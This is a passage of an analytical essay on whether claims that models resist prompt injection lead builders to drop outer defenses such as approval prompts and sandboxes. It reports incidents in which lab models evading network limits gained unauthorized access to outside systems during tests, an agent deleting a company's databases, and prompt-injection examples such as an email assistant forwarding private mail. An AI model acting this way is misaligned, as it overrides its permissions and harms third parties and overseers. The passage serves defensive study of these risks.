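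A frightening experience can restore a sense of danger, but perhaps not for long. In *Impact of Repeated Virtual Reality Safety training*, Umair, Seo and Koo (2024) had 45 doctoral students walk along virtual scaffolding on a high-rise building, where anyone who didn't wear a harness could experience a simulated fall. The students rated the danger before the training and after each of three weekly sessions. Their average score rose from 5.18 to 5.70 after the first session, then fell to 5.22 after the second and 4.97 after the third.

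The initial rise was barely significant, and the study had no comparison group and measured opinions instead of behavior. Because every session used the same accidents, the students may have lost their fear only of the simulation, not of real scaffolding. A security team that shows its developers the same staged prompt injection every month could have the same problem.

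## Whether AI builders are removing outer defenses

Users of AI coding agents are giving up at least one outer defense, human approval of each action. It is much harder to tell whether they do this because they trust the model to resist attack, since bored or hurried users can end up with the same settings as confident ones.

### Fewer approvals in Claude Code

Anthropic published the most detailed figures in August 2026, when it explained why auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by hand that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, a share that was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point run the agent with permission checks off or told it not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter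 of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

The 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because approving nearly everything is correct if nearly every command is harmless. The handwritten rules are more worrying, because many are very broad. Some allow any shell command. Others let the agent run any Python program, which is nearly as permissive, since a short program can delete or upload files. Anthropic reports 5% for the first kind and 43% for the second, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Almost half of active users had in effect stopped reviewing shell commands under the first reading, and about a quarter under the second.

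Part of the growth comes from how Anthropic measures it. A rule stays in the settings file until somebody deletes it, so a user who writes one counts from then on. The 62% figure is also cumulative. The share of sessions that start with checks off is a better guide to current behavior, but Anthropic gave only one value for it, which can't show a trend.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around 10 times. (A turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next.) Anthropic concluded that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do it by stepping in when something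 goes wrong.

The study may overstate how much individual users change. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have approved actions freely from the start, while more cautious people may have used the agent less or stopped using it. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been switching to settings they had wanted all along.

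Interrupting is also a poor substitute for approval when the danger is prompt injection. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An injected command can upload a folder in seconds, before anyone watching has a reason to step in.

These figures cover only approvals, and a developer who switches off the prompts may have put the agent in a sandbox first, exchanging one defense for another. The February study estimated that, among agents customers built on Claude, about 80% of actions came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. This estimate is rough because Claude made the judgments from individual actions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic staff from checking the underlying data by hand. There seem to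 be no published figures on the use of sandboxes or network limits over time, so nobody outside the labs can say whether builders are removing those as well.

### Habit, convenience or belief

The strongest public claims about built-in robustness came with Opus 5 in July 2026, after users had chosen the settings that Anthropic counted in June. Until then, both Anthropic and OpenAI had said publicly that prompt injection remained unsolved. Boris Cherny's posts therefore can't explain the loosening in these figures, though they may have encouraged more of it later.

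Approvals also kept loosening around the release of Opus 4.8 in May, although attackers could fool it in coding more easily than they could its predecessor. If users were following robustness closely, fewer should have been writing new approval rules. But Anthropic published only an average growth rate, which could hide a slowdown of a few weeks. Most users probably hadn't heard about the regression, so they had little reason to tighten approvals.

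In the February study, the 99.9th percentile of the agent's turn length nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It grew smoothly across model releases instead of jumping with each one. Anthropic suggested that experienced users were gradually building trust and attempting more ambitious work while the product improved. This seems more consistent with users getting used to the agent than with them responding to announcements.

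This evidence is weaker than it first seems. New models usually code better, which is an obvious reason to let an agent work for longer, yet run lengths didn't visibly jump when new models came out. The lack of jumps can therefore hardly rule out that developers respond to better security. The longest runs also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled within weeks and the newcomers used the agent differently. And a long run doesn't mean that a defense is missing, since the agent may be working in a sandbox.

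How much people delegate depends partly on what they know. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated each user's understanding of the task on a five-point scale. The agent took about 5 actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. After Anthropic adjusted for the month, the model family, the type of work and other factors, each step up the scale went with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from bottom to top. These users had access to the same models and the same news about them, so robustness claims can't account for that difference, though this comparison would not detect an effect that such claims had on all users equally.

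Some users who have given their reasons often cite convenience. According to Anthropic, the payroll software company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of permission requests and were moving toward bypassing checks entirely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who had heard of a security problem approved more actions without close review, which also looks more like habit than a careful response to news.

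Familiarity with an agent and trust in it matter too, but both can come from months of uneventful use rather than a lab's claims. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Practitioners' decisions about permissions depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, where the agent was running and how familiar they were with the agent. How closely they checked its work varied with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of a mistake. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so toolmakers shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

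People who approve less may be supervising in other ways. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers, who also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed it afterward. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. That may work for ordinary bugs, but a program can pass all its tests even if the agent has sent a password to a stranger.

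The timing and the reasons people give suggest that habit and convenience are the main causes of fewer approvals. None of this evidence comes from comparing people who saw a robustness claim with similar people who did not, so a smaller effect of such claims could easily have gone unnoticed.

### What developers at IBM said

Approval data mostly describe people using a finished product. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for others to use. The developers came from different product teams, and all had worked on reducing the risks of an agent. In interviews of about an hour, each developer ranked five risks to their own product and explained the order. They then chose one risk their team had tried to reduce and listed its causes, its consequences and the defenses against it.

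Fourteen of the 35 said their ranking depended on how robust they thought the system was, including the model, its tools and its overall design. When they trusted those parts, they tended to give the related risk a lower priority. Much as pessimists predict, one developer was less concerned that agents would invent tool calls because they "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models".

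This isn't quite risk compensation for built-in robustness, though, because the developer was talking about accidental errors, and an attacker looks for the cases where a usually reliable model fails. "Robustness" in the study also covers much more than the model. Thirteen developers judged it partly by the data protections they already had and how data moved through the system, so some of them may have relaxed because of an outer defense. And when a team gives a risk low priority, it usually doesn't build a new defense, which is different from removing an old one. Lee and colleagues describe no developer who dropped a defense after hearing that a model resisted attack.

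The developers gave several other reasons for leaving defenses out. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work, 12 the damage to the agent's performance, 10 competing business priorities and 9 a lack of time. One said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Fifteen said some risks came from components other teams had built or fell outside their own responsibilities, which resembles moral hazard.

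Twenty-two developers mentioned engineering costs and 14 mentioned confidence, but this doesn't mean that costs matter more. The counts come from open conversation, and a developer who didn't mention a reason may still have been influenced by it. All the developers worked for one company, and the researchers chose people with experience of reducing risks, so these developers may be more careful than most builders. People also tend to describe their past decisions as more deliberate than they were.

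A robustness claim could do harm even if no one removes a defense. The study found that developers gave some risks a higher priority because nobody knew how to deal with them. One ranked leaks of confidential data highly because the way to reduce them "is not fully understood yet". Prompt injection has been that kind of risk for years. If developers came to believe that labs had largely solved it, they might give it lower priority and never add a network limit they would otherwise have built. Data on removed defenses would not show this effect.

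### Defenses missing at the labs

Staff at AI labs know more about their models than other builders do, yet in 2026 some of them left out defenses that would have helped. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. No attacker had injected instructions, so the incidents are evidence of how far the labs relied on their models to behave well, and only indirect evidence of how far they trusted the models to resist attack.

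OpenAI's incident took place in July and affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards in its public products to its internal tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly lists what was missing in three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, to which it added a fourth in September.

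| Missing defense | Lab | Reason the lab gave |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block hacking requests | Both | The lab wanted to measure what the model could do |
| Complete network isolation | OpenAI | Some work needed browsing or software packages |
| Product instructions and automatic action check | OpenAI | No separate reason |
| Live monitoring of the model's reasoning | OpenAI | Monitoring had focused on staff use of coding agents |
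| Live monitoring able to stop a test | Anthropic | An earlier security effort had overlooked evaluations |
| Limits stated in the prompt | Anthropic | None |
| A routine check that the sandbox was sealed | Anthropic | None |

The labs deliberately left out the hacking filters. They run these tests because a model may be dangerous, and a filter that blocks hacking would hide how dangerous it is, so the choice had little to do with trust in the model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company disabled certain safeguards "so that the results reflect a model's true capabilities". The labs had never extended most of the other defenses to these tests, which looks more like neglect than a decision to take more risk.

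The same reason doesn't justify the lack of monitoring, because a monitor that only watches for an escape and alerts a person doesn't make the model any worse at the test.

Later experiments suggest that the missing defenses would have helped considerably. The instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Anthropic tested its defenses on its three main incidents and found that the filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, while auto mode's check would have blocked two. Both companies ran these tests after they knew what to look for, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the defenses work.

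Anthropic described its mistake as "largely relying on a single layer of defense". That layer was the configuration of the test environment, not the model. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and considered it sound. According to its technical report, the company balanced security against usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". Both labs seem to have trusted an outer defense too much. If so, the incidents support the earlier warning that a sandbox can make people careless about everything else at least as strongly as they support the same warning about robust models.

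### Was trust in the models the reason?

Alderson thinks that confidence in AI robustness may have contributed to weak sandboxing at the leading labs. He sees Cherny's statement that Anthropic had "largely solved" prompt injection in practice as an example of an attitude he has encountered among other people at these labs. He argues that they accept defenses that work most of the time because they are used to systems that are right most of the time. He considers the labs' sandboxing so weak that any security specialist he knows would have rejected OpenAI's design. He acknowledges that he is inferring the connection between this attitude and the weak sandboxing, and notes that OpenAI hasn't explained why it configured the network rules as it did.

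The attitude may be real, but there is little evidence linking it to the incidents. Cherny was discussing the July results for Opus 5. OpenAI staff had first seen an agent getting around its internet restrictions in late May, and Anthropic's earliest incident dates from January, so his remark can't have influenced how either lab set up those tests. It could still reflect a belief that people at the labs already held. Showing that this belief mattered would require evidence about the staff who designed the tests, which Cherny's post doesn't provide. OpenAI's public position was also much more cautious than his.

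Alderson's point about outbound traffic explains Anthropic's incidents even less well. They happened in a testing partner's environment, where a configuration error had left internet access open. Anthropic says the new default block on its computing clusters came out of a security effort that began in early April, and that it did most of that work before July. It started the effort because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic would probably not have done that if it had felt safe because its models were robust.

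Others outside the labs share Alderson's general worry. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six external reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They described how relying too heavily on AI could lead an organization to let its safety systems weaken, leaving gaps that a later model might exploit. They raised this as a possibility and had no evidence that it had happened.

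There is better evidence that people saw warning signs and carried on. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected service offline, fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed testing two days later. The breach of Hugging Face followed within a week. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes these gaps in monitoring and governance.

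OpenAI hasn't said why the staff let the June test continue. They may have trusted the models or the sandbox, thought that strange network activity was normal in a hacking test, or been reluctant to lose the results. The pattern partly resembles NASA's response to the O-rings, but OpenAI made repairs in July, so its staff had not simply come to accept the problem.

Incidents at Anthropic went unnoticed for months. In a letter to the company, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The January incident, which Anthropic found in August, had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records, and only after the tests were over.

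Both labs have since added many of the missing defenses. Builders who had left them out through overconfidence would do this, but so would any company that had broken into another company's systems, even if the original cause was haste or oversight.

Outside investigators could ask the people involved, but they have had little opportunity so far. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, which excludes the June decision. Alderson adds that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside METR's remit. Anthropic has agreed to a broader METR investigation, lasting at least eight weeks, in which employees may share confidential information. METR could use it to ask the staff who arranged the tests what they had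 expected the models to do, and whether those expectations were why they had so few other defenses.

### The missing experiment

Interviews and usage data can't show how builders would have behaved if they had never heard a robustness claim. An experiment could show this by randomly varying the claim builders see and recording which defenses they set up, but nobody seems to have published one.

An experiment to test whether claims of built-in robustness lead developers to drop other defenses would not be very hard to run. Researchers could ask developers to set up an agent for a realistic job, such as answering customers' email. Everyone would get the same model, but with different descriptions. One group would read nothing about security, a second would read the model's measured attack success rate, and a third would read the same figure along with a claim that the model's maker had largely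 solved prompt injection. The researchers would record whether each developer used a sandbox, which network addresses and customer data the agent could reach, and which actions needed approval. Any consistent difference between the groups would come from the descriptions.

The researchers could then attack every finished agent with the same injections and count how many did harm. To calculate an offset share, they would need a fourth group that worked with an older, weaker model and received an honest description of it. They could then run the new model in this group's setups to measure how far risk would have fallen if developers had not changed their behavior. Comparing that drop with the other groups' results would show how much of it developers had offset.

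Suppose 25% of developers switch off approvals when they read nothing about security, and 35% do so after reading the strongest claim. Researchers would need about 330 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Anthropic's approval trial had 1,053 testers, enough for three groups of that size. Unlike that trial, a new experiment should penalize carelessness, for example by reducing a developer's payment when an attack succeeds. If the researchers varied whether the developer or an imaginary customer bore the loss, they could also measure moral hazard.

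A lab could also run the experiment on real users. When it released a more robust model, it could show an accurate statement about prompt injection to a random half of its customers and compare both groups' settings over the following months. Some people in the other half would hear the news elsewhere, so the comparison would probably understate the effect. The lab would have to keep its default settings the same during the experiment. Anthropic made auto mode the default within weeks of releasing Opus 5, so simply comparing approvals in Claude Code before and after the release can no longer separate the effect of its robustness claims from that of the new default.

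## What keeps builders from removing defenses they need

Some remedies work regardless of why a builder removes a defense. For example, a sandbox that nobody can switch off protects files whether the developer is tired or overconfident. James Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation include a motive to change behavior and the freedom to change it, and remedies that limit either one can also help when developers are tired or rushed. More accurate claims about robustness can help only builders who pay attention to such claims.

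### Settings that are hard to undo

A default protects people who never open the settings menu. Auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, also suspends the broad permissions that users granted earlier. Those permissions apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

Anthropic designed the automatic check never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Companies can add their own prohibitions, which hold even when an employee asks for the action. Administrators can also choose the default mode for everyone, as Garner Health did for all 550 of its employees.

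Users who are free to leave auto mode can still avoid all of these safeguards. The new default may also not reach the people who need it most, such as those who had already set Claude Code to start with permission checks off. They got at most one invitation to switch, and there seem to be no published figures on how many accepted.

Anthropic's trial with paid testers didn't examine whether defaults or fixed refusals stop people from removing protections. Seat belt laws offer some indirect evidence, since belt use rose about twice as much where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted. Firm rules may also work better than gentle ones for builders, but they block more legitimate work.

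A company can also limit what the agent can do, whatever mode its user picks. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of PocketOS, a software company. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, and was possible because the agent's access token carried too many permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that cover a single task. Expiry also restores the protection automatically when a temporary permission runs out.

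### Defenses that cost less

The IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed often reduced risk by giving their agents less autonomy or simpler goals, which also made the products less useful. Builders have little to gain by removing a defense that leaves the agent just as useful, whereas a warning about prompt injection doesn't change the tradeoff between risk and usefulness.

In August, Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers a small fee for the extra processing that the automatic check needs. Gusto's switch to auto mode suggests that a less annoying defense can replace a worse habit, but Gusto is only one customer, and Anthropic chose to publish its story.

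This approach could help more with sandboxes, since Anthropic's main objection to them was the maintenance. The developer described earlier, who spends 35 hours a year answering prompts, would save time with a sandbox that took a day to set up and an hour a month to maintain. The saving would be larger if the sandbox came with the product and already worked with common tools. It is reasonable to expect builders to keep sandboxes on for longer when they are easier to set up, but nobody seems to have tested this.

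### When an inner defense may replace an outer one

Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, has a rule for deciding when code can do without a sandbox. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates it to 2019. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a piece of code may have at most two of these three properties:

- It handles untrustworthy input, such as a file from an unknown website.
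- Its developers wrote it in an unsafe language, such as C++, in which a small mistake can let an attacker overwrite the program's memory.
- It runs with high privilege, so it can do most of what the computer's user can do.

A C++ program that decodes pictures from the web has the first two properties, so it has to run in a sandbox. If developers rewrite it in a memory-safe language, which prevents memory errors, they can run it without a sandbox. Chromium suggests this for some formats on Android phones, where starting the separate process that a sandbox needs takes a lot of resources.

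In Chrome, a safe programming language can replace an outer defense like the sandbox, but only under strict rules. The language has to be on an approved list. Some safe languages, such as Rust, let programmers turn off protections for a few lines. Those lines must be as few as possible, sit behind a safe interface and come with an explanation of why they are safe, and an expert has to review them. A safe-looking wrapper around C++ code doesn't count. Chrome's security team generally refuses to approve changes that break these rules, so the developer who wants to skip the sandbox doesn't make the final decision.

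Today's language models would not meet these terms, because training doesn't rule out prompt injection the way a memory-safe language rules out memory errors. A closer precedent is RE2, a library that searches text for patterns. Chromium's developers trust it with hostile input partly because people have tested it against such input for years. But they also trust it because it accepts only a limited set of patterns, whereas a language model accepts any text.

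Builders could still borrow another of Chromium's methods, converting a complicated input into a simple one before a more privileged process handles it. For example, a sandboxed process can turn a downloaded picture into plain rows of pixels. For the purchasing manager's agent from the beginning, a model with no access to files could read each supplier's page and pass on only a price and a delivery date. A hostile page could still list a false price, but it couldn't use a price or a date to pass on an instruction to upload the contracts folder.

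The rule addresses a real problem, since all but about 5 of 130 public critical bugs in Chromium were obviously memory errors as of March 2019. Malwarebytes' *Google to support the use of Rust in Chromium* reports that memory bugs in Android declined steadily as its developers adopted safer languages. This is evidence for the languages more than for the rule, which has no comparable test. Some Chromium code still breaks the rule. On Windows, the networking code is written in C++, handles untrusted data and doesn't run in a sandbox by default. Chromium developers acknowledge that the rule has kept them from releasing some features, and Google allowed Rust partly to make the rule easier to follow.

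### Meta's rule for agents

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) adapts Chromium's rule to prompt injection. Under the rule, an agent may do no more than two of the following in one session: process untrustworthy input, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise the agent, or the builder needs another reliable check.

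Meta's main example is an assistant called Email-Bot that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant can read untrusted messages, access private emails and send mail, so removing any one of these abilities stops it.

| What Email-Bot gives up | How the builder does it | Why the attack fails | What the user loses |
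|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | The spam never reaches the model | Help with mail from strangers |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | There is nothing worth stealing | Help with the real inbox |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | The stolen emails go nowhere | Quick replies to new contacts |

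The last option is probably the most practical, because an email assistant that can't see the inbox is useless and a trusted friend's account can be hijacked. Of the two ways to do it, a fixed list of recipients is stronger than having the user confirm drafts, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Meta warns that a user might blindly confirm a draft, and the approval figures from Claude Code suggest that many would.

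The rule makes some removals easy to judge without knowing the model's attack success rate. If the builder of Email-Bot drops approval for replies and puts nothing in its place, the agent breaks the rule because it has all three abilities and no supervision. Dropping approvals for an agent that reads only files written by the company's staff would not break the rule. Meta also suggests labeling each tool with the abilities it gives an agent, so that software could block an unsafe combination or ask for approval.

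Meta acknowledges that following the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. No attacker was involved at PocketOS, and an agent that can access and delete a database satisfies the rule as long as it reads nothing from outsiders.

The rule also applies only "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection", and Meta doesn't define "reliably". A builder who read in July 2026 that Anthropic had "largely solved" prompt injection in practice could conclude that the rule no longer applied. Chromium handles this better by specifying what properties a substitute for the sandbox must have. An equivalent for agents might specify a maximum attack success rate, the kind of attacker the model must be tested against, and a reviewer outside the product team.

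Meta gives no test results for its rule. The logic is sound for data theft, because an attacker has to get a message in, reach private data and send that data out, so blocking any one of these steps prevents the theft. It is unknown how often builders follow the rule under deadline pressure.

### Claims that builders can use

AI companies have no common standard for reporting resistance to prompt injection. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what four of them had published that spring. Anthropic gave attack success rates for four kinds of use. OpenAI gave one score, for attacks it already knew about on connections to outside services. That score fell from 0.998 to 0.963 between models. If it is the share of attacks the model resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Google claimed better resistance without giving a number. Meta tested its outer defenses on a public benchmark, where they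 cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%.

Even an accurate figure can describe a product the builder isn't using. Anthropic's 0.5% rate for Opus 4.8 in a browser came from its own products with every safeguard on. VentureBeat points out that a company connecting its own software directly to the model doesn't get those safeguards, so the relevant figure is 31.5%.

A model's settings also affect how well it resists attacks. In Anthropic's tests, turning off Opus 4.8's written reasoning raised the attack success rate in coding from 7.03% to 17.44% but lowered it in the browser from 31.5% to 17.8%. A defense can also look much weaker when attackers try repeatedly. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, safeguards only reduced an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to an earlier VentureBeat article.

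A useful claim would therefore give the exact model version and settings, the kind of use, who the attackers were and how many tries they had. It would also report the attack success rate with and without outer defenses, per attempt and per scenario. Anthropic's system cards come close to this, but a post calling the problem largely solved does not. Builders also need new figures at every upgrade, since a newer model can be less robust, as Opus 4.8 was in coding. VentureBeat advises them to set a pass mark in advance and run their own tests before release, because a vendor's tests use the vendor's prompts and permissions.

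Companies have a reason not to publish fuller figures, because doing so can make them look worse than competitors that publish less. Anthropic's 31.5% was the highest rate that any of the four published that spring, largely because the others published nothing comparable. Buyers can reduce this incentive by treating any use without a published rate as untested, as VentureBeat advises. No one has tested whether fuller figures would persuade builders to keep their defenses.

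### What the EU, courts and insurers require

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how AI companies can show that they meet their safety obligations under the EU's AI Act. Following the code is optional, because companies can show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

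The code requires companies to have safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but it doesn't require any particular layer or number of layers. It mentions input filters and gradual release to vetted users only as examples. Still, several provisions would make it harder to drop a safeguard quietly. A company must leave a safety margin in case safeguards are "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". It must also compare the model's risk with and without its safeguards, and state the conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, it must update its report to the EU's AI Office.

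These duties have little effect on most builders. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and the chapter covers large-scale risks from the models themselves. A firm that switches off approvals in an email agent built on another company's model has no duty under the code to tell anyone.

Liability applies after the damage is done. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* notes that a claim may depend on showing a defect, negligence or a lack of reasonable care. These standards don't specify which defenses a builder should keep, but a company that dropped a sandbox because of a social media post, without doing its own tests, could have trouble convincing a court that it had taken reasonable care.

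Insurers are still working out what to cover, with some selling policies specifically for AI and others excluding AI losses from existing ones. Cyber Daily's *Cyber insurers change policies to cover rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies in August, partly to decide whether a rogue agent counts as a cyber criminal. Chubb suggests asking which controls insurers expect and whether these are implicit conditions of cover. If they are, a company that removes one could lose its cover. Adversa AI reports that QBE expects access controls, monitoring, audit trails and defenses against prompt injection to be in place already, and that underwriters want proof that somebody has tested them. Adversa sells such testing, so it may overstate what underwriters want.

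Insurance can also create moral hazard, unless a company's premium or coverage depends on its defenses. The German bonus scheme for truck drivers suggests that financial rewards can make people more careful, but copying it directly would be risky because successful prompt injections are rare and easy to miss. A bonus for a year without incidents might mostly reward luck, or discourage staff from reporting incidents.

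### A say in the rules and a record of near misses

The roofing researchers, de la Garza and colleagues, advise employers to give workers a say in safety decisions, citing the pizza drivers who became more careful after helping to set a goal. They also suggest teaching people about risk compensation, but describe this as a hypothesis for future studies.

Their advice seems to conflict with protections that nobody can switch off. A company could combine the two by requiring every agent to have a limit on where it can send data, while letting engineers choose the tool and draw up the list of approved addresses. The engineers would then have fewer reasons to work around the limit. This approach is untested with software developers.

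Near misses show builders what their defenses do. For an AI agent, a near miss is an attack that gets past the model but fails because of an outer defense. Samwald and colleagues treat near misses as a reason for a company to reconsider whether its model is still acceptably safe. Lee and colleagues found that developers at IBM had no reliable way to tell whether their controls worked, and a log of near misses would also help with that problem.

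Someone has to check what the log contains. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included an action that the automatic check had blocked. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is useful, but false alarms would also raise the figure. An empty log is hard to interpret too. If a network limit blocks no attacks all year, the true average could still be as high as three attacks a year (at the 95% confidence level), or the limit could be broken. Planting a few harmless injections and checking whether the defense catches them would help show which is the case.

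### A test before dropping a layer

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful precedent. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in this paper covers an imaginary AI assistant whose users might try to cause large-scale harm with it. The developer sets a maximum level of risk, keeps attacking its own safeguards after release, and fixes them before the forecast risk passes the limit. The developer also has to defend an explicit claim that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use, so anyone who wanted to remove one would first have to rewrite the argument.

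Most builders won't write a full safety case, but they could answer four questions before dropping a layer:

1. Which attacks and mistakes does the layer stop now?
2. Without it, what is the worst thing the agent could do before something independent stopped it?
3. Does total risk stay below the break-even point, even on a pessimistic reading of the tests?
4. What would make the builder put the layer back, and who is watching for it?

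OpenAI recommends asking something like the second question and recording in advance what should trigger a new review. Nobody has tried the complete test on real teams, so it is only a reasonable proposal.

Suppose a chain of dental clinics has an agent that reads patients' emails, looks up their records and writes replies. A receptionist approves each reply, which takes 100 minutes a day at 300 replies and 20 seconds each. The clinics are about to upgrade to a more robust model and want to drop the approvals.

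The approval log shows that receptionists sometimes stop a suspicious reply, but more often correct a wrong price. The new model's resistance to injection won't prevent wrong prices, so the clinics decide to keep approval for any message that mentions money. For the other replies, the worst case is an email that makes the agent send patients' records to a stranger, which nothing would stop if approvals were removed.

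The old model followed 4% of injected instructions in the clinics' own tests, and receptionists missed half of the resulting replies, so the break-even figure for dropping approvals is 4% × 50% = 2%. The new model followed 2 of 400 injections, or 0.5%. But the clinics also plan to use the agent at twice as many sites, and they estimate that each successful attack would do three times as much damage with nobody reading the replies. This brings the new model's figure to 0.5% × 2 × 3 = 3%, so dropping approvals would raise total risk by half.

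The clinics then consider a fixed rule that lets the agent reply only to the address on the patient's record. They expect about one in ten otherwise successful attacks to get past it, mainly when the attacker is also a patient. The pessimistic column below uses a 1.8% attack success rate for the new model, the top of the 95% confidence interval for 2 successes in 400 independent attempts.

| Choice after the upgrade | Risk compared with before | Pessimistic estimate |
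|---|---|---|
| Drop approvals | 150% | 540% |
| Keep approvals | 25% | 90% |
| Drop approvals, add the address rule | 15% | 54% |

The address rule is safer than the receptionists and saves them most of their 100 minutes. It also fits Meta's rule, because the agent can no longer choose freely whom to write to. Before relying on it, the clinics should test it with attacks that beat the new model, since the one-in-ten figure is only an estimate.

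They write down that they will restore approvals if the provider changes the model version, a planted injection gets through, or anyone gives the agent a new tool, and they make one named person responsible for checking. Six months later, a dentist asks for the agent to send X-rays to outside specialists. The address rule would have to allow new recipients, so they restore approvals until someone redoes the calculation.
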